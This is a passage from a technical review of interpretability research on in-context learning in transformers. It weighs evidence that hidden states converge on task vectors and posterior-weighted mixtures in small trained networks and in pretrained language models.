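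The first layer of the Markov-chain network seems close to this case. Its ratio is 0.037, but when Yan and colleagues added the task label to a regression that already included the current token and the network's output, the label explained only about 3 to 5 per cent of the remaining variance. They conclude that long-context stability holds at every layer. That fits the definition, but at the first layer the stability mostly reflects the current token.

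A simple tally of the rolls would also produce a low ratio. Suppose the hidden state contained only two things: the current roll, written as six coordinates with a 1 for the face showing and 0 elsewhere, and the frequency of each face so far. For three dice drawn at random, the expected variances after 128 rolls are:

- 0.833 from the current roll
- 0.079 from the differences between the dice
- 0.006 from sampling noise in the frequencies

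The ratio is about 0.006, which is within the range Yan and colleagues measured. Such a state satisfies long-context stability, but it contains only face counts and doesn't use the fact that only three dice are possible. The dice ratios are therefore good evidence that most of the variation has settled, but weak evidence that the network has identified the die.

### Comparing the leftover with the task

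A more informative measure would hold the current token fixed. Among hidden states with the same current token, it would ask what share of the variance the task fails to explain:

leftover variance / (leftover variance + variance due to the task)

The value is 1 if the task makes no difference to the hidden state and 0 if the task accounts for all the variation. In the invented example, it is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for the original numbers and 1 when the two tasks produce the same numbers. For the tally of dice rolls, it is about 0.065, roughly ten times the ordinary ratio. A state containing only the current roll and the die's identity would score close to 0 by roll 128, so this measure would help distinguish recognizing the die from counting rolls.

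Research on image classifiers already uses a similar comparison. Late in training, a classifier's internal vectors for images of the same class tend to bunch around the class mean, a pattern known as neural collapse. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, track it with the quantity

tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, the plus sign marks a generalised inverse, and C is the number of classes. In the last hidden layer of a network trained on handwritten digits, this fell from 1.25 before training to 0.004 at the end. Their networks are not transformers, and the bunching develops over training, not over the length of a text.

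This formula would need a change to test long-context stability, because the generalised inverse leaves out scatter in any direction along which the class means don't differ. With three tasks and a fixed token, the means differ along at most two directions, so the formula would leave out scatter in the other 126. Stability requires the remainder to vanish in every direction, so the measure proposed here uses total variances.

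The published figures for the Markov-chain network allow rough estimates of the proposed measure. After the sixth layer, about half of the between-group variance arises because the task's effect differs between tokens. All of that variance depends on the task, so the measure can't exceed 0.01. After the fourth layer, Yan and colleagues describe the variances due to task and token as comparable, which puts the measure at about 0.02. After the first layer, the task label contributes little, which suggests a value near 1. The late layers of this network are thus the best evidence that a trained hidden state can settle on something specific to the task.

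### What happens with 64 extra tasks

All of these ratios come from networks trained on only three tasks. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues report the ratio for Markov-chain networks trained on more tasks. Three major tasks supplied 90 per cent of the training texts, and 64 minor tasks shared the other 10 per cent. If each step used as many texts as before, each major task supplied more than a million texts and each minor task about 6,000.

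After the fourth layer, the ratios in these networks were:

| Alphabet | Middle of the text | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| Eight symbols | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Two symbols | 0.254 | 0.181 |

The original network, with six symbols and three tasks, had a ratio of 0.012 at the same layer and the last position, so the extra tasks seem to raise the unexplained share more than tenfold. On the measure that holds the token fixed, the result would be between 0.16 and 0.43 for eight symbols, and between 0.18 and 0.49 for two. The lower limits apply if the token contributes nothing by itself, and the upper limits apply if the task matters only through its interaction with the token.

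The comparison is not clean, because the alphabet size changed along with the number of tasks and the transition tables were new random draws. The number of layers, the length of the texts and the number of training steps stayed the same. Alphabet size is an unlikely explanation for the higher ratios, since the ratio was higher with both eight symbols and two than with six. Training a network with eight symbols and no minor tasks would separate the effect of alphabet size from that of the number of tasks.

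#### Why extra tasks might raise the ratio

In the eight-symbol network, the cause is unlikely to be uncertainty about the task that even an ideal reader would have. Each transition moves the log-odds between two random tables by nearly a nat on average, and a text has 191 transitions. Each major task also starts with a large advantage because it is 192 times as common as any one minor task.

A more likely cause is that the network no longer relies only on memorised tasks and starts to estimate the transition table from the text. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, found that above a threshold in transformer size and training set size, the transformer learned to estimate transition probabilities from the context instead of memorising training patterns.

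In their own six-symbol networks, Yan and colleagues found that the switch happened at roughly 150 minor tasks. They attributed it mainly to each task getting less data as the number of tasks grew. When they kept each minor task's share of the data constant, networks with up to 256 minor tasks still relied on memorised tasks. A network with 64 minor tasks is below the threshold, but it may already combine memorisation with the behaviour seen above it.

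Estimates vary from text to text even when the task is the same. In 192 tokens from an eight-symbol alphabet, each symbol appears about 24 times, so the estimate of a transition probability of 1/8 has a standard error of 0.07, more than half the probability itself. If a hidden state contained only the estimated odds for the next symbol, its ratio would be about one third. Adding the identity of the current token would lower this ratio, so a measured value of 0.16 is plausible.

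The same calculation is less accurate for two symbols. Each symbol appears about 96 times, and the predicted ratio for typical tables is only about 0.03, but the measured ratio is 0.18. The gap would be smaller if the three tables happened to be similar, because that would reduce the variance due to the task. Otherwise, something besides noisy estimates must contribute to the measured ratio.

Yan and colleagues also trained the eight-symbol networks for 100,000 steps and report better results than after 30,000, with a ratio that falls along the text and with depth, much as it did in the original network. After longer training, the switch also came at higher numbers of tasks, which fits the idea that the network had more time to memorise. So the higher ratio may partly reflect unfinished training, but it still weakens any inference from three tasks to language models, which learn from far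 more varied texts.

### A limit inferred from fewer than 200 tokens

The longest text in these experiments has 192 tokens, and the regression network receives at most 63 complete pairs before its last prediction. Yan and colleagues plot the ratio at each position, and the curves fall, but this doesn't show that the limit is zero.

The ratio was 0.005 after the sixth layer of the Markov-chain network. If it falls like 1/t, the rate in the bound of Xu and Fang, it would have been 0.010 at position 96 and would be 0.0001 at position 10,000. If it instead falls towards a floor of 0.003, it would have been 0.007 at position 96 and would still be 0.003 at position 10,000. The two curves differ by a few thousandths within the range of the experiment, but only the first satisfies the definition. Fitting both kinds of curve to the measurements, with error bars from several training runs, would be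 a first step towards telling them apart.

The question matters more in practice for the networks with 64 extra tasks. If the middle of the text means about position 96, a 1/t decline would halve the ratio of leftover to explained variance by the last position. The ratio fell by a factor of about 3 with eight symbols and 1.5 with two. If it kept falling as 1/t from the last position, it would reach 0.01 after about 3,600 tokens with eight symbols and 4,200 with two. Both figures are around twenty times the training length, and the network's behaviour might change for other reasons in texts that long.

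A small floor, such as a leftover of half a per cent, would not matter much to someone averaging hidden states into a task vector. But the mathematical claim requires the leftover to shrink to zero as the context grows, and these experiments make that plausible without establishing it.

### Independent tests

No other group appears to have measured this ratio in transformers trained from scratch. The closest experiment is in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), which also uses small transformers and random Markov chains. It trains the networks on texts of 200 or 400 tokens from mixtures of chains in which the next token depends on the last one, two or three tokens. It then compares the networks' predictions at different context lengths with those from counting pairs, triples or longer runs of tokens. This shows how predictions change with context length, but not whether the hidden states settle,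 because different hidden states can lead to the same prediction.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) provides stronger replication, with 45 trained networks from 15 random starting points for each of three variations in the training data. Each network has two layers and 4,051 parameters, and the networks predict their training data accurately. But the sequences are only a few tokens long, too short to show whether a state settles in a long context. Xu and Fang did follow convergence over hundreds of examples in their regression test, but with weights set by hand.

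The main ratios that Yan and colleagues report seem to come from one trained network per experiment, and so from one random draw of three tasks. The draw affects the ratio, because three similar dice would leave less variance between tasks than three very different ones. They used new random seeds to check the effects of altering hidden states, but not to check the ratio. The code is public, and repeating the measurement on twenty dice networks, each with its own three dice, would take a little over three hours of training on the same graphics card. Measuring an untrained network as well would show how much of the settling comes from averaging alone.

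## What form does the settled state take, and does the model use it?

Long-context stability requires hidden states with the same task and current token to converge, but they can converge to any vector. Yan and colleagues define three stronger properties that describe this vector in terms of task vectors, and they test whether the later layers use it.

### A task part plus a token part

The first property, additivity, requires that in long contexts

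h_t ≈ μ_t + θ_z + ν_{s_t}

Here μ_t is the average hidden state at position t, θ_z is the task vector for the actual task, and ν_{s_t} is a vector for the current token. The expected squared error of the approximation must shrink to zero as t grows. Changing the task then shifts the hidden state in the same way regardless of the current token.

Additivity implies long-context stability, because the cell mean approximates the hidden state at least as well as this sum does:

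E‖h_t − μ_t(z, s_t)‖² ≤ E‖h_t − (μ_t + θ_z + ν_{s_t})‖²

If the right-hand side goes to zero, so does the expected squared remainder on the left.

The earlier example with two tasks and two tokens can be changed to show that the converse is false. The group means were 2 and 12 for task A, and 6 and 16 for task B. They are additive because switching from A to B adds 4 with either token. If task B's two means are swapped, to 16 and 6, the scatter within each group doesn't change and the residual variance ratio is still 1/30. But switching from A to B now adds 14 with the first token and subtracts 6 with the second, so the means can't be written as a task part plus a token part.

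The interaction share measures this failure. It is the part of the between-group variance that the best sum misses, which is 0 in the original example and 0.86 after the swap. At the last position of the text, Yan and colleagues found these shares:

| After layer | Dice | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
| Second | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Third | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Fourth | 0.013 | 0.125 |
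| Fifth | 0.007 | 0.420 |
| Sixth | 0.004 | 0.512 |

In the regression network, the share was below 0.01 up to the ninth layer and reached 0.117 by the fifteenth.

A low interaction share can be misleading because its denominator, like that of the residual variance ratio, includes the token's own variance. After the fourth Markov layer, task and token contribute about equally, so an interaction share of 0.125 means roughly 22 per cent of the variance that depends on the task also depends on the token.

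The pattern across experiments makes sense if late layers hold the prediction. For dice, the correct odds don't depend on the current roll, so a state that holds them has no interaction between task and roll. For Markov chains, every pair of task and current token has its own randomly drawn row of odds. If a hidden state held only these odds, the interaction share would average 10/17, or 0.59, over random draws of the three tables. The measured share of 0.512 is not far below that.

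### Mixtures weighted by the posterior

Early in a text, the task may still be uncertain. The second property covers this case by allowing a mixture:

h_t ≈ μ_t + Σ_k β_{t,k} θ_k + ν_{s_t}

The weights β_{t,k} depend on the context, are never negative and add up to 1. With three tasks, the task vectors are the corners of a triangle. Equal weights put the task part of the hidden state at the centre, and a weight of 1 on one task puts it at that task's corner.

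The third property identifies the weights with the posterior:

β_{t,k} ≈ P(z = k | s_1, …, s_t)

This implies the second property, because probabilities are also non-negative and sum to 1. Once the posterior concentrates on the true task, the mixture reduces to θ_z, which gives additivity.

To test these properties, Yan and colleagues estimated the task vectors by averaging hidden states from late positions. They then found the weights that best fitted each new hidden state and compared them with the posterior from Bayes' rule. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of the same length. After the fourth layer of the Markov-chain network, the results were:

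| | Task vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state variance the mixture explains | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Average Hellinger distance between weights and posterior | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Positions where both favour the same task | 100% | 72% |
| Posterior variance the weights explain | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A distance of 0.11 is about the difference between giving a task 98 per cent of the weight and giving it all of the weight, or between a 65–35 split across two tasks and an even one.

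The control matters most for the first row, where random vectors already reach 0.58, presumably because the overall mean and the token vectors explain much of the variance on their own. The true task vectors explain about three quarters of the remaining variance.

Matching the posterior is also easier than it looks from these figures. An ideal reader is almost certain of the task after a few dozen tokens, so at most positions in a 192-token text the comparison only tests whether the hidden state is near the corner for the correct task. The early positions are more informative, and the weights followed the posterior there too as evidence accumulated.

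This geometry does not depend on the task labels. Yan and colleagues also removed the effect of the current token, reduced the hidden states to their main directions of variation and clustered them without labels. Every cluster contained texts from a single task, and the cluster centres worked as well as the averages computed using the labels.

The state might also store pair frequencies rather than the posterior. The posterior is a function of those frequencies, so a state that held either would correlate with both. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tried to separate the two for Markov chains by measuring how well a linear decoder could recover the chain's identity, or the pair frequencies, from the network's task vector. When the number of chains was small enough for the network's width, the vector contained more information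 about the chain's identity than they would expect from a vector optimised to store pair frequencies. They conclude that the vector represents the posterior.

### From a mixture to a prediction

A hidden state that mixes task vectors in this way contains everything the ideal predictor needs. Yan and colleagues prove that two more transformer layers can compute the ideal prediction from it to any chosen accuracy.

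Their construction starts with a lookup. The first extra layer has one unit for each pair of task k and token a, which computes

max(0, weight of task k + match − 1)

where "match" is 1 if a is the current token and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the current token is a five. The unit for the first task and a five gives 0.7, while the unit for the first task and a six gives max(0, −0.3), which is 0. Each unit then multiplies its output by the next-token odds for its own pair. The total is the average of the three tasks' predictions, weighted by the posterior. The second extra layer takes logarithms, to cancel the exponential in the final softmax.

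With three tasks and six tokens, the lookup needs only 18 units, and each feed-forward layer of the trained networks has 512. The proof assumes that every next-token probability is above zero and that the task and token vectors are linearly independent before centring. It shows that a network could use the mixture, but not that training finds this solution.

### What changes with depth

The lookup also suggests why additivity should fail near the output. The lookup replaces the sum of a task part and a token part with odds specific to each task-token pair.

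Yan and colleagues looked for this change in the Markov-chain network by regressing its hidden states on the task label, the current token and the network's output logits (the scores it converts into next-token probabilities). They used positions 170 to 189 of 8,192 texts. For each predictor, the table shows what share of the variance left unexplained by the other two it explains.

| | First and second layers | Third layer | Sixth layer |
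|---|---|---|---|
| Task label | 0.03–0.05 | about 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Current token | 0.89–0.94 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.73 |
| Output logits | 0.04–0.05 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

The task label makes its largest separate contribution in the third and fourth layers. It adds less in later layers because the logits already contain much of the information about the task. Together, the three predictors explain 92 to 97 per cent of the variance at every layer.

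The logits account well for the last layer's hidden state partly because the network computes them from it. Even so, six logits could have accounted for very little of a 128-component vector.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the late loss of additivity is "not a genuine task-token interaction" but a sign of the coming prediction. It seems to be both, because in a Markov chain the correct prediction itself depends on how task and token combine. The regression identifies what the interaction is for, but it doesn't show that the interaction is absent.

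In the sixth layer, the hidden state is stable but not additive. The task and token explain all but 0.5 per cent of the total variance, but the mixture of task vectors explains only 52 per cent. The fitted weights still follow the posterior, even more closely than in the middle layers, so the hidden state's position in the triangle remains informative. However, a large part of the state lies outside the triangle, which makes the middle layers a better place to extract a task vector to add to other hidden states.

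#### Narrowing down the task layer by layer

With three unrelated tasks, a network can collect all the evidence it needs in one pass over the text. Depth could matter more when tasks form a hierarchy. Raj and Reddy (2026) analyse this case in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* In their theory, each layer averages a limited number of statistics over the context, and the feed-forward part uses the results so far to determine what the next layer measures. In a one-layer network, all the measurements are fixed in advance.

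For regression tasks whose coefficients follow a normal distribution, this flexibility doesn't help. The uncertainty left after a measurement depends on what the network measured and not on the result, so the best plan is the same whatever the result. Networks of different depths reached about the same loss when they could collect the same total number of statistics.

Raj and Reddy then arranged 256 possible tasks as the leaves of an eight-level binary tree. Each task has non-zero coefficients only along its own path, and the sign of each coefficient determines which one comes next. Three noiseless measurements in sequence narrow the 256 tasks to 32. In this setting, networks that measured one statistic per layer beat one-layer networks that measured the same total number of statistics, but they did worse than the theory's adaptive strategy.

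Another experiment recorded the attention keys, which determine what each layer measures, while a network processed one task, and inserted them while it processed another. The loss rose sharply if the two tasks' paths separated early and the replacement began in an early layer. It hardly changed if the tasks were neighbours or the replacement began in a late layer. This is causal evidence that the results of earlier measurements guide later ones. The main experiments use simplified attention without a softmax, but the advantage of depth also appeared, at least qualitatively, with ordinary softmax attention.

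If larger networks work this way, a hidden state in an early layer could settle on a group of related tasks instead of a single one. The state would satisfy long-context stability, but all the tasks in the group would have the same task vector at that layer.

### Replacing the task component

All the evidence about weights and layers so far could hold even if the later layers ignored the triangle and predicted from something else that happens to correlate with it. Yan and colleagues tested this by changing the hidden state and letting the network finish its computation. At one layer, they replaced h_t with

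μ_t + Σ_k α*_k θ_k + (I − P)(h_t − μ_t)

The matrix P projects onto the plane of the task vectors, so the last term keeps everything outside that plane. The new weights α*_k are a random point in the triangle, unrelated to the text. If the later layers read the task from the plane, the output should move towards a mixture of the three tasks' predictions, weighted by α*_k.

Altering the network moved its output closer to an arbitrary target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In regression, the typical error relative to the target fell from 2.8 to 1.1. The starting values compare the unaltered network with that target, so they don't measure the network's mistakes.

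Several controls on the Markov-chain network, where the starting divergence is 0.23, rule out simpler explanations:

| What the intervention used | Divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| Correct task vectors | 0.062 |
| Only the task with the largest target weight | 0.092 |
| Task vectors rotated by 60° within their plane | 0.112 |
| Two task vectors swapped | 0.143 |
| All three task vectors in the wrong places | 0.198 |
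| Random vectors of the same length | 0.223 |

Random vectors barely help, so the effect is specific to the task plane. Within that plane, the result depends on assigning each corner to the right task. Using only the leading task works less well, which also indicates that the network can respond to a mixture of tasks rather than just one.

These experiments show that the task component influences the prediction roughly as the theory describes. About a quarter of the original divergence remains, so they don't show that the component is the only influence. They also force the network into states it would rarely reach by itself, such as an even mixture of tasks after 150 tokens of clear evidence.

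#### A belief that records only the direction of the evidence

A network can use a belief without storing the posterior as a set of weights. The two-layer networks in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* read groups of three tokens, a cause and two effects in random order. Each effect matches the cause with probability p. If p is 0.8, one effect gives the matching value of the cause log-odds of 1.39, or a probability of 80 per cent. Two agreeing effects give 2.77, or 94 per cent, and two conflicting effects cancel out.

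After attention, the hidden state is almost exactly a sum of one term per token, with a negligible cross-term. But attention roughly averages the two terms, so a second effect that agrees with the first doesn't change the model's belief about the cause. The hidden state's component along the direction that represents this belief takes only three values, one for each value of the cause and zero when the evidence conflicts.

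The missing strength comes from the final normalisation, which divides the vector by its own spread. Averaging two tokens shortens other parts of the vector, so the network divides by a smaller number and the belief grows. For combinations that never appeared in training, the vector shrank only 67 per cent as much as usual, and the log-odds fell short of the correct value. Examining only the direction of belief after attention would miss the difference between 80 and 94 per cent, which the network's predictions reflect.

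An intervention on this belief can be tested strictly because Bayes' rule links two predictions. With p at 0.8, a push that raises the probability of one value of the cause to 80 per cent should raise the probability of a matching second effect to 68 per cent. The networks followed this relation over the range of pushes tested, most accurately where the link between cause and effect was strongest.

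### Tasks absent from training

A network trained on only a fixed set of tasks can assign nearly all its probability to the wrong one. In the earlier example, the bag held a fair die and a loaded die that lands on six half the time. If someone instead rolls a new die that lands on six 40 per cent of the time, an ideal reader who considers only the two original dice gains an average of 0.13 nats of evidence per roll for the loaded die over the fair one. After many rolls, the reader is almost certain that the loaded die is being rolled, even though it is the new one.

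A reader prepared for any die would count. If every set of odds is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for a six after t rolls is

(number of sixes + 1) / (t + 6)

which gives 0.39 after 40 sixes in 100 rolls. For Markov chains, the same rule applies to the symbols that have followed the current one.

The plane of three task vectors has too few dimensions for such estimates, because a die has five independent odds and the plane has only two dimensions. Yan and colleagues consider networks in which small changes in the hidden state cause only small changes in the prediction. They prove that if the number of independent odds is much larger than the dimension of the task-vector space, such a network can predict new tasks accurately only if some of its hidden states are not close to that space. The proof doesn't determine in which direction those states lie from the space.

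In networks trained on three major tasks and a varying number of minor ones, the hidden states for the major tasks converged on the corners of a triangle. With no minor tasks, hidden states for new tasks stayed in or near this triangle. With 1,024 minor tasks, they moved well outside it in a nearly perpendicular direction, while states for the major tasks still converged on their corners.

Yan and colleagues tested whether the two sets of directions have different functions by suppressing each in turn in the middle layers. They searched for the second set using only minor tasks and required it to be perpendicular to the task vectors. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy the network normally gains from context. Values above 100 mean that the network did worse than with no useful context, which is possible because the intervention subtracts more than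 the whole component.

| | Task vectors suppressed: major tasks | Task vectors suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: major tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Markov chains | 132 | 13 | 2 | 100 |
| Regression | 84 | −1 | 3 | 85 |

Suppressing random directions reduced performance on new tasks by only 2 to 3 per cent. The directions that matter for new tasks also correspond to the expected statistics. For dice, face frequencies explain 88 per cent of the variation along these directions in the last layer, and for Markov chains, pair frequencies explain 75 per cent. A hidden state that tracks such frequencies should settle as they do, even though the network has no task vector for the new die.

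The right angle needs more support, because the search required it and because small random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the Markov-chain search without that requirement. From the third layer on, the directions that mattered most for new tasks overlapped the task plane no more than random directions would. At the layer they followed through training, the overlap began at five to nine times the chance level and fell as the network learned to handle new tasks, so the network learns the separation.

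The separation of information is incomplete, though. In the first four layers, the directions from which a linear decoder can best recover a new task's pair frequencies lie mostly inside the task plane. Inside the plane, the hidden state reflects which known tasks the new one resembles, but the network's prediction for the new task depends mainly on directions outside the plane.

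## Do pretrained language models show the same convergence?

Averaging hidden states over many prompts removes most of the remainder, so the average can approach the task vector even while individual states stay scattered around it. Long-context stability is a claim about individual states, but most experiments on pretrained models report averages.

Yan and colleagues computed the residual variance ratio only for the small networks they trained. They used other measures to look for the same geometry in pretrained models, because nobody knows which tasks a language model has learned or how common each was in its training text. None of the other groups discussed below reports the ratio either.

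### Word tasks in twelve models

Yan and colleagues tested 12 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 12 of the word tasks that Todd and colleagues used. The tasks include translating a word into French and giving its antonym or past tense. Each prompt contained 20 solved examples and then a query word followed by a colon. The researchers took the hidden state at that colon, built each task vector from 100 prompts, and evaluated on 60 other prompts per task.

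They then described each new hidden state as a mixture of five task vectors, with weights that add up to 1. After one example, the correct task had the largest weight in 18 to 32 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. After four examples, it had the largest weight in at least 97 per cent of cases in every model. After 20, it did in all cases, and its weight averaged 0.94 to 0.96.

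That average is weaker evidence than it looks. When least-squares weights are constrained only to add up to 1, they are a linear function of the hidden state, so the average weight equals the weight of the average state. Because the task vectors are themselves averages over prompts of the same kind, the average weight should be near 1 however widely the individual states scatter. The 100 per cent figure does concern individual states, but it requires only that they fall on the correct side of the boundaries between tasks, which is possible even when the clusters are wide.

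A better guide to the scatter is the share of a state's squared distance from the overall mean that lies within the space of the task vectors. In the 11 text-only models, this share averaged 0.51 to 0.67 at each model's best layer, which was between 41 and 71 per cent of the way through the network. The current token is a colon in every prompt, and a state can't be closer to its own task's average than to the space of task vectors, which contains that average. The leftover share of variance when the current token is fixed should therefore be at least roughly 0.33 to 0.49, compared with an estimate of about 0.02 for the fourth layer of the small Markov-chain network.

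The comparison is unfair to the pretrained models because their hidden states should also reflect the query word. A fairer test would fix the query word and change only the 20 examples. Without it, we can't tell how much of the leftover variation comes from the query and how much from the particular examples, which should stop mattering. Testing 50 sets of examples for each of 60 queries and 12 tasks would take 36,000 short prompts per model.

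#### Unnatural tasks and the exception

As a control, Yan and colleagues invented tasks unlikely to appear in a model's training data, such as repeating the query word twice or spelling the usual answer backwards. For these tasks, at most 12 per cent of the squared distance in the text-only models lay within the space of the familiar task vectors. So a prompt with 20 examples doesn't by itself move the hidden states into that space.

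Gemma 3 4B, the only multimodal model in the set, was the only one that did not cleanly separate familiar tasks from other input. The share was 0.70 for familiar tasks, but it was also 0.41 for unnatural tasks and 0.38 for ordinary prose with no task, because Gemma's hidden states have a large component in common whatever the input. The model also had the highest median accuracy on familiar tasks, 80 per cent, so a model can do these tasks well without that separation.

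Llama 3 8B shows the reverse, since the largest weight identified the task on every prompt but the model's median accuracy was 8 per cent. The score counts only the first token of the answer, and accuracy this low from a capable model may indicate a problem with the prompt format. If the result is taken at face value, the hidden state identified the task even when the model answered wrongly.

### Personas

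The second study treats a persona as the latent task and first-person statements as the text it produces. Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Belief dynamics reveal the dual nature of in-context learning and activation steering*, had examined this setting through behaviour. They inferred a model's belief about its persona from its yes-or-no answers and fitted an S-shaped curve to the way that belief changed. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, adapted the curve for another task. In their version, the log-odds after N pieces of evidence are

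b + γ N^(1−α)

where b is the initial bias, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further evidence loses its value. The log-odds for the loaded die grow in proportion to the number of rolls, which corresponds to an α of 0. If α is 0.5, doubling the accumulated evidence takes four times as many statements.

Yan and colleagues looked for the belief in the hidden state instead. Each of their prompts lists N statements from one of three personas (psychopathy, interest in science or agreeableness) and ends with "Another statement about myself:". They took the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The table gives the results for psychopathy in the sixth layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over three sequences of statements.

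| Number of statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Share of squared distance in the task plane | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The experiment's design largely determines the values at both ends of the first row. With no statements, the three personas have identical prompts, so each weight must be one third. With 128 statements, the prompts have the same form as those used to compute the task vectors, so the weight should be near 1. The slow rise in between is more informative. Most readers could tell 16 statements by a psychopath apart from 16 by a science enthusiast, but the weight after 16 statements is only 0.60.

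The second row is more informative about individual states. Its prompts have no query word and all end with the same line, so the persona is nearly all that a predictor needs from the context. The share of the squared distance in the task plane rose to 0.72 for psychopathy, 0.81 for interest in science and 0.67 for agreeableness. Some of the remainder is error in the task vectors, since each comes from only three contexts. This is the best evidence in either study that individual states in a pretrained model become more alike as the context grows, at least relative to the differences between tasks. But there were only three sequences per persona, and the values were still changing quickly between 64 statements and 128, the longest context measured.

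#### A posterior or a proportion

Yan and colleagues also built contexts of 32 statements, some from psychopathy and the rest from interest in science. The weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with the fraction of psychopathy statements, with a correlation of 0.985. They take this as the counterpart of the intermediate beliefs in their small networks.

Suppose an ideal reader considered only the pure personas, and each statement shifted the log-odds between two of them by one nat. With 24 statements from one persona and 8 from the other, the net evidence would be 16 nats, or odds of nearly nine million to one, so the reader would be almost certain of the first persona. The weight in the hidden state, however, was intermediate. A near-linear response suggests that the model averages over the statements rather than computing a posterior over three fixed personas. Results from the early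 layers are also consistent with averaging, which a single layer of attention can do. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the weight on the correct persona was already 0.955 after the first layer with 128 statements.

With five personas in the question-and-answer format of Bigelow and colleagues, the weight in Llama rose from 0.20 to about 0.7. Its correlation with the log-odds of the model's answers was 0.92 across the different numbers of statements. This doesn't show that the answers depend on the weight, because two quantities that both rise as the context grows will correlate strongly. The last-layer states also split into two groups according to whether the upcoming answer was "Yes" or "No", even under a single persona.

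Both studies are observational. Yan and colleagues did not alter any hidden states in the pretrained models, and they list such interventions as future work.

### A grid that appears in the averages

The closest counterpart to the Markov-chain experiment is graph tracing, the task that Yang and colleagues built their double-convergence theory to explain. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated text by moving between neighbouring words on the grid and gave it to Llama-3.1-8B, which had to predict a valid next step. Once the grid is known, the next word depends only on the current one.

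To see how the model represented the words, Park and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each word over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. After 1,400 words, the averages in layer 26 formed a recognisable, slightly distorted copy of the grid. They measured the change with the Dirichlet energy,

Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the average state for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low value means that neighbours on the grid are also close together in the hidden states. The energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply.

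The model kept its earlier knowledge. When the words were days of the week arranged in a scrambled ring, the two main directions in the hidden state still showed the usual order of the week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model also learned to follow the new ring, so a task-specific component can accompany correct predictions even when it is small compared with the rest of the hidden state.

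#### How copying could produce the same picture

A window of 50 tokens contains about two visits to a corner word and four to a word in the middle. Each point in these plots is therefore an average of a few states, and it doesn't show how far apart those states were.

Suppose each word has its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, and the hidden state at each position is the current word's vector plus the previous word's. On a large grid, where every word has four neighbours, the average state for a word is its own vector plus a quarter of each neighbour's. These averages begin to reproduce the grid, because the squared distance between two of them is 1.5 for neighbours, 2.25 for words that touch diagonally, and 2.5 for words far apart.

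The average converges to a function of the grid and the current word, but the individual states do not converge, so long-context stability fails. Each state contains the neighbour that happened to come just before, and its expected squared distance from the average is 0.75 after both 100 words and 100,000. To distinguish this case from real convergence, an experimenter would need many different walks on one grid that reach the same word at the same position.

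The 2026 post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* points out that a much simpler rule solves the task: if B followed A earlier, predict B when A appears again. Groups of attention heads called induction circuits apply this rule, which always predicts a valid step because consecutive words are always neighbours. Disabling these heads substantially reduced the real model's accuracy, which is evidence that copying matters there. The model may therefore not need the grid-like layout to choose its next word.

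#### Two graphs in one context

Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to distinguish copying from knowledge of the whole graph by mixing walks on a grid with walks on a ring in one context. With equal amounts of each and the same 16 words, the averages in Llama-3.1-8B showed both layouts, in perpendicular planes. They argue that copying local transitions would produce a single blend. They also report that the geometry changed along with behaviour, but their measure doesn't support this for the ring. The ring's normalised energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew, and a lower value is supposed to mean a better layout.

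They also took pairs of prompts that ended on the same word but came from different graphs, and replaced the last hidden state of one prompt (the recipient) with that of the other (the donor). In late layers, this transferred the preference between graphs almost completely. That is partly unavoidable, because after the last layer the prediction depends only on the state that was replaced. The effect extended to links that had never appeared in the recipient prompt, but the donor prompt was 1,400 tokens long and would have shown them many times, so copying within the donor could explain that result too.

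Their steering experiment is more informative. They took the average difference between grid and ring states and added five times that vector to the final states of new ring prompts. This recovered 45 per cent of the difference between the two graphs' predictions, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. So the average difference influences predictions, but the experiment doesn't show how closely individual states follow it.

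### Layouts that fade or go unused

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that whether hidden states preserve a layout as the context grows depends on the model and the layout. They repeated the graph task on lines and grids with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, again averaging states over windows of 50. In OLMo, the layout of a 16-word line appeared quickly but collapsed much later in the context, although it should persist if hidden states settle on a summary of it.

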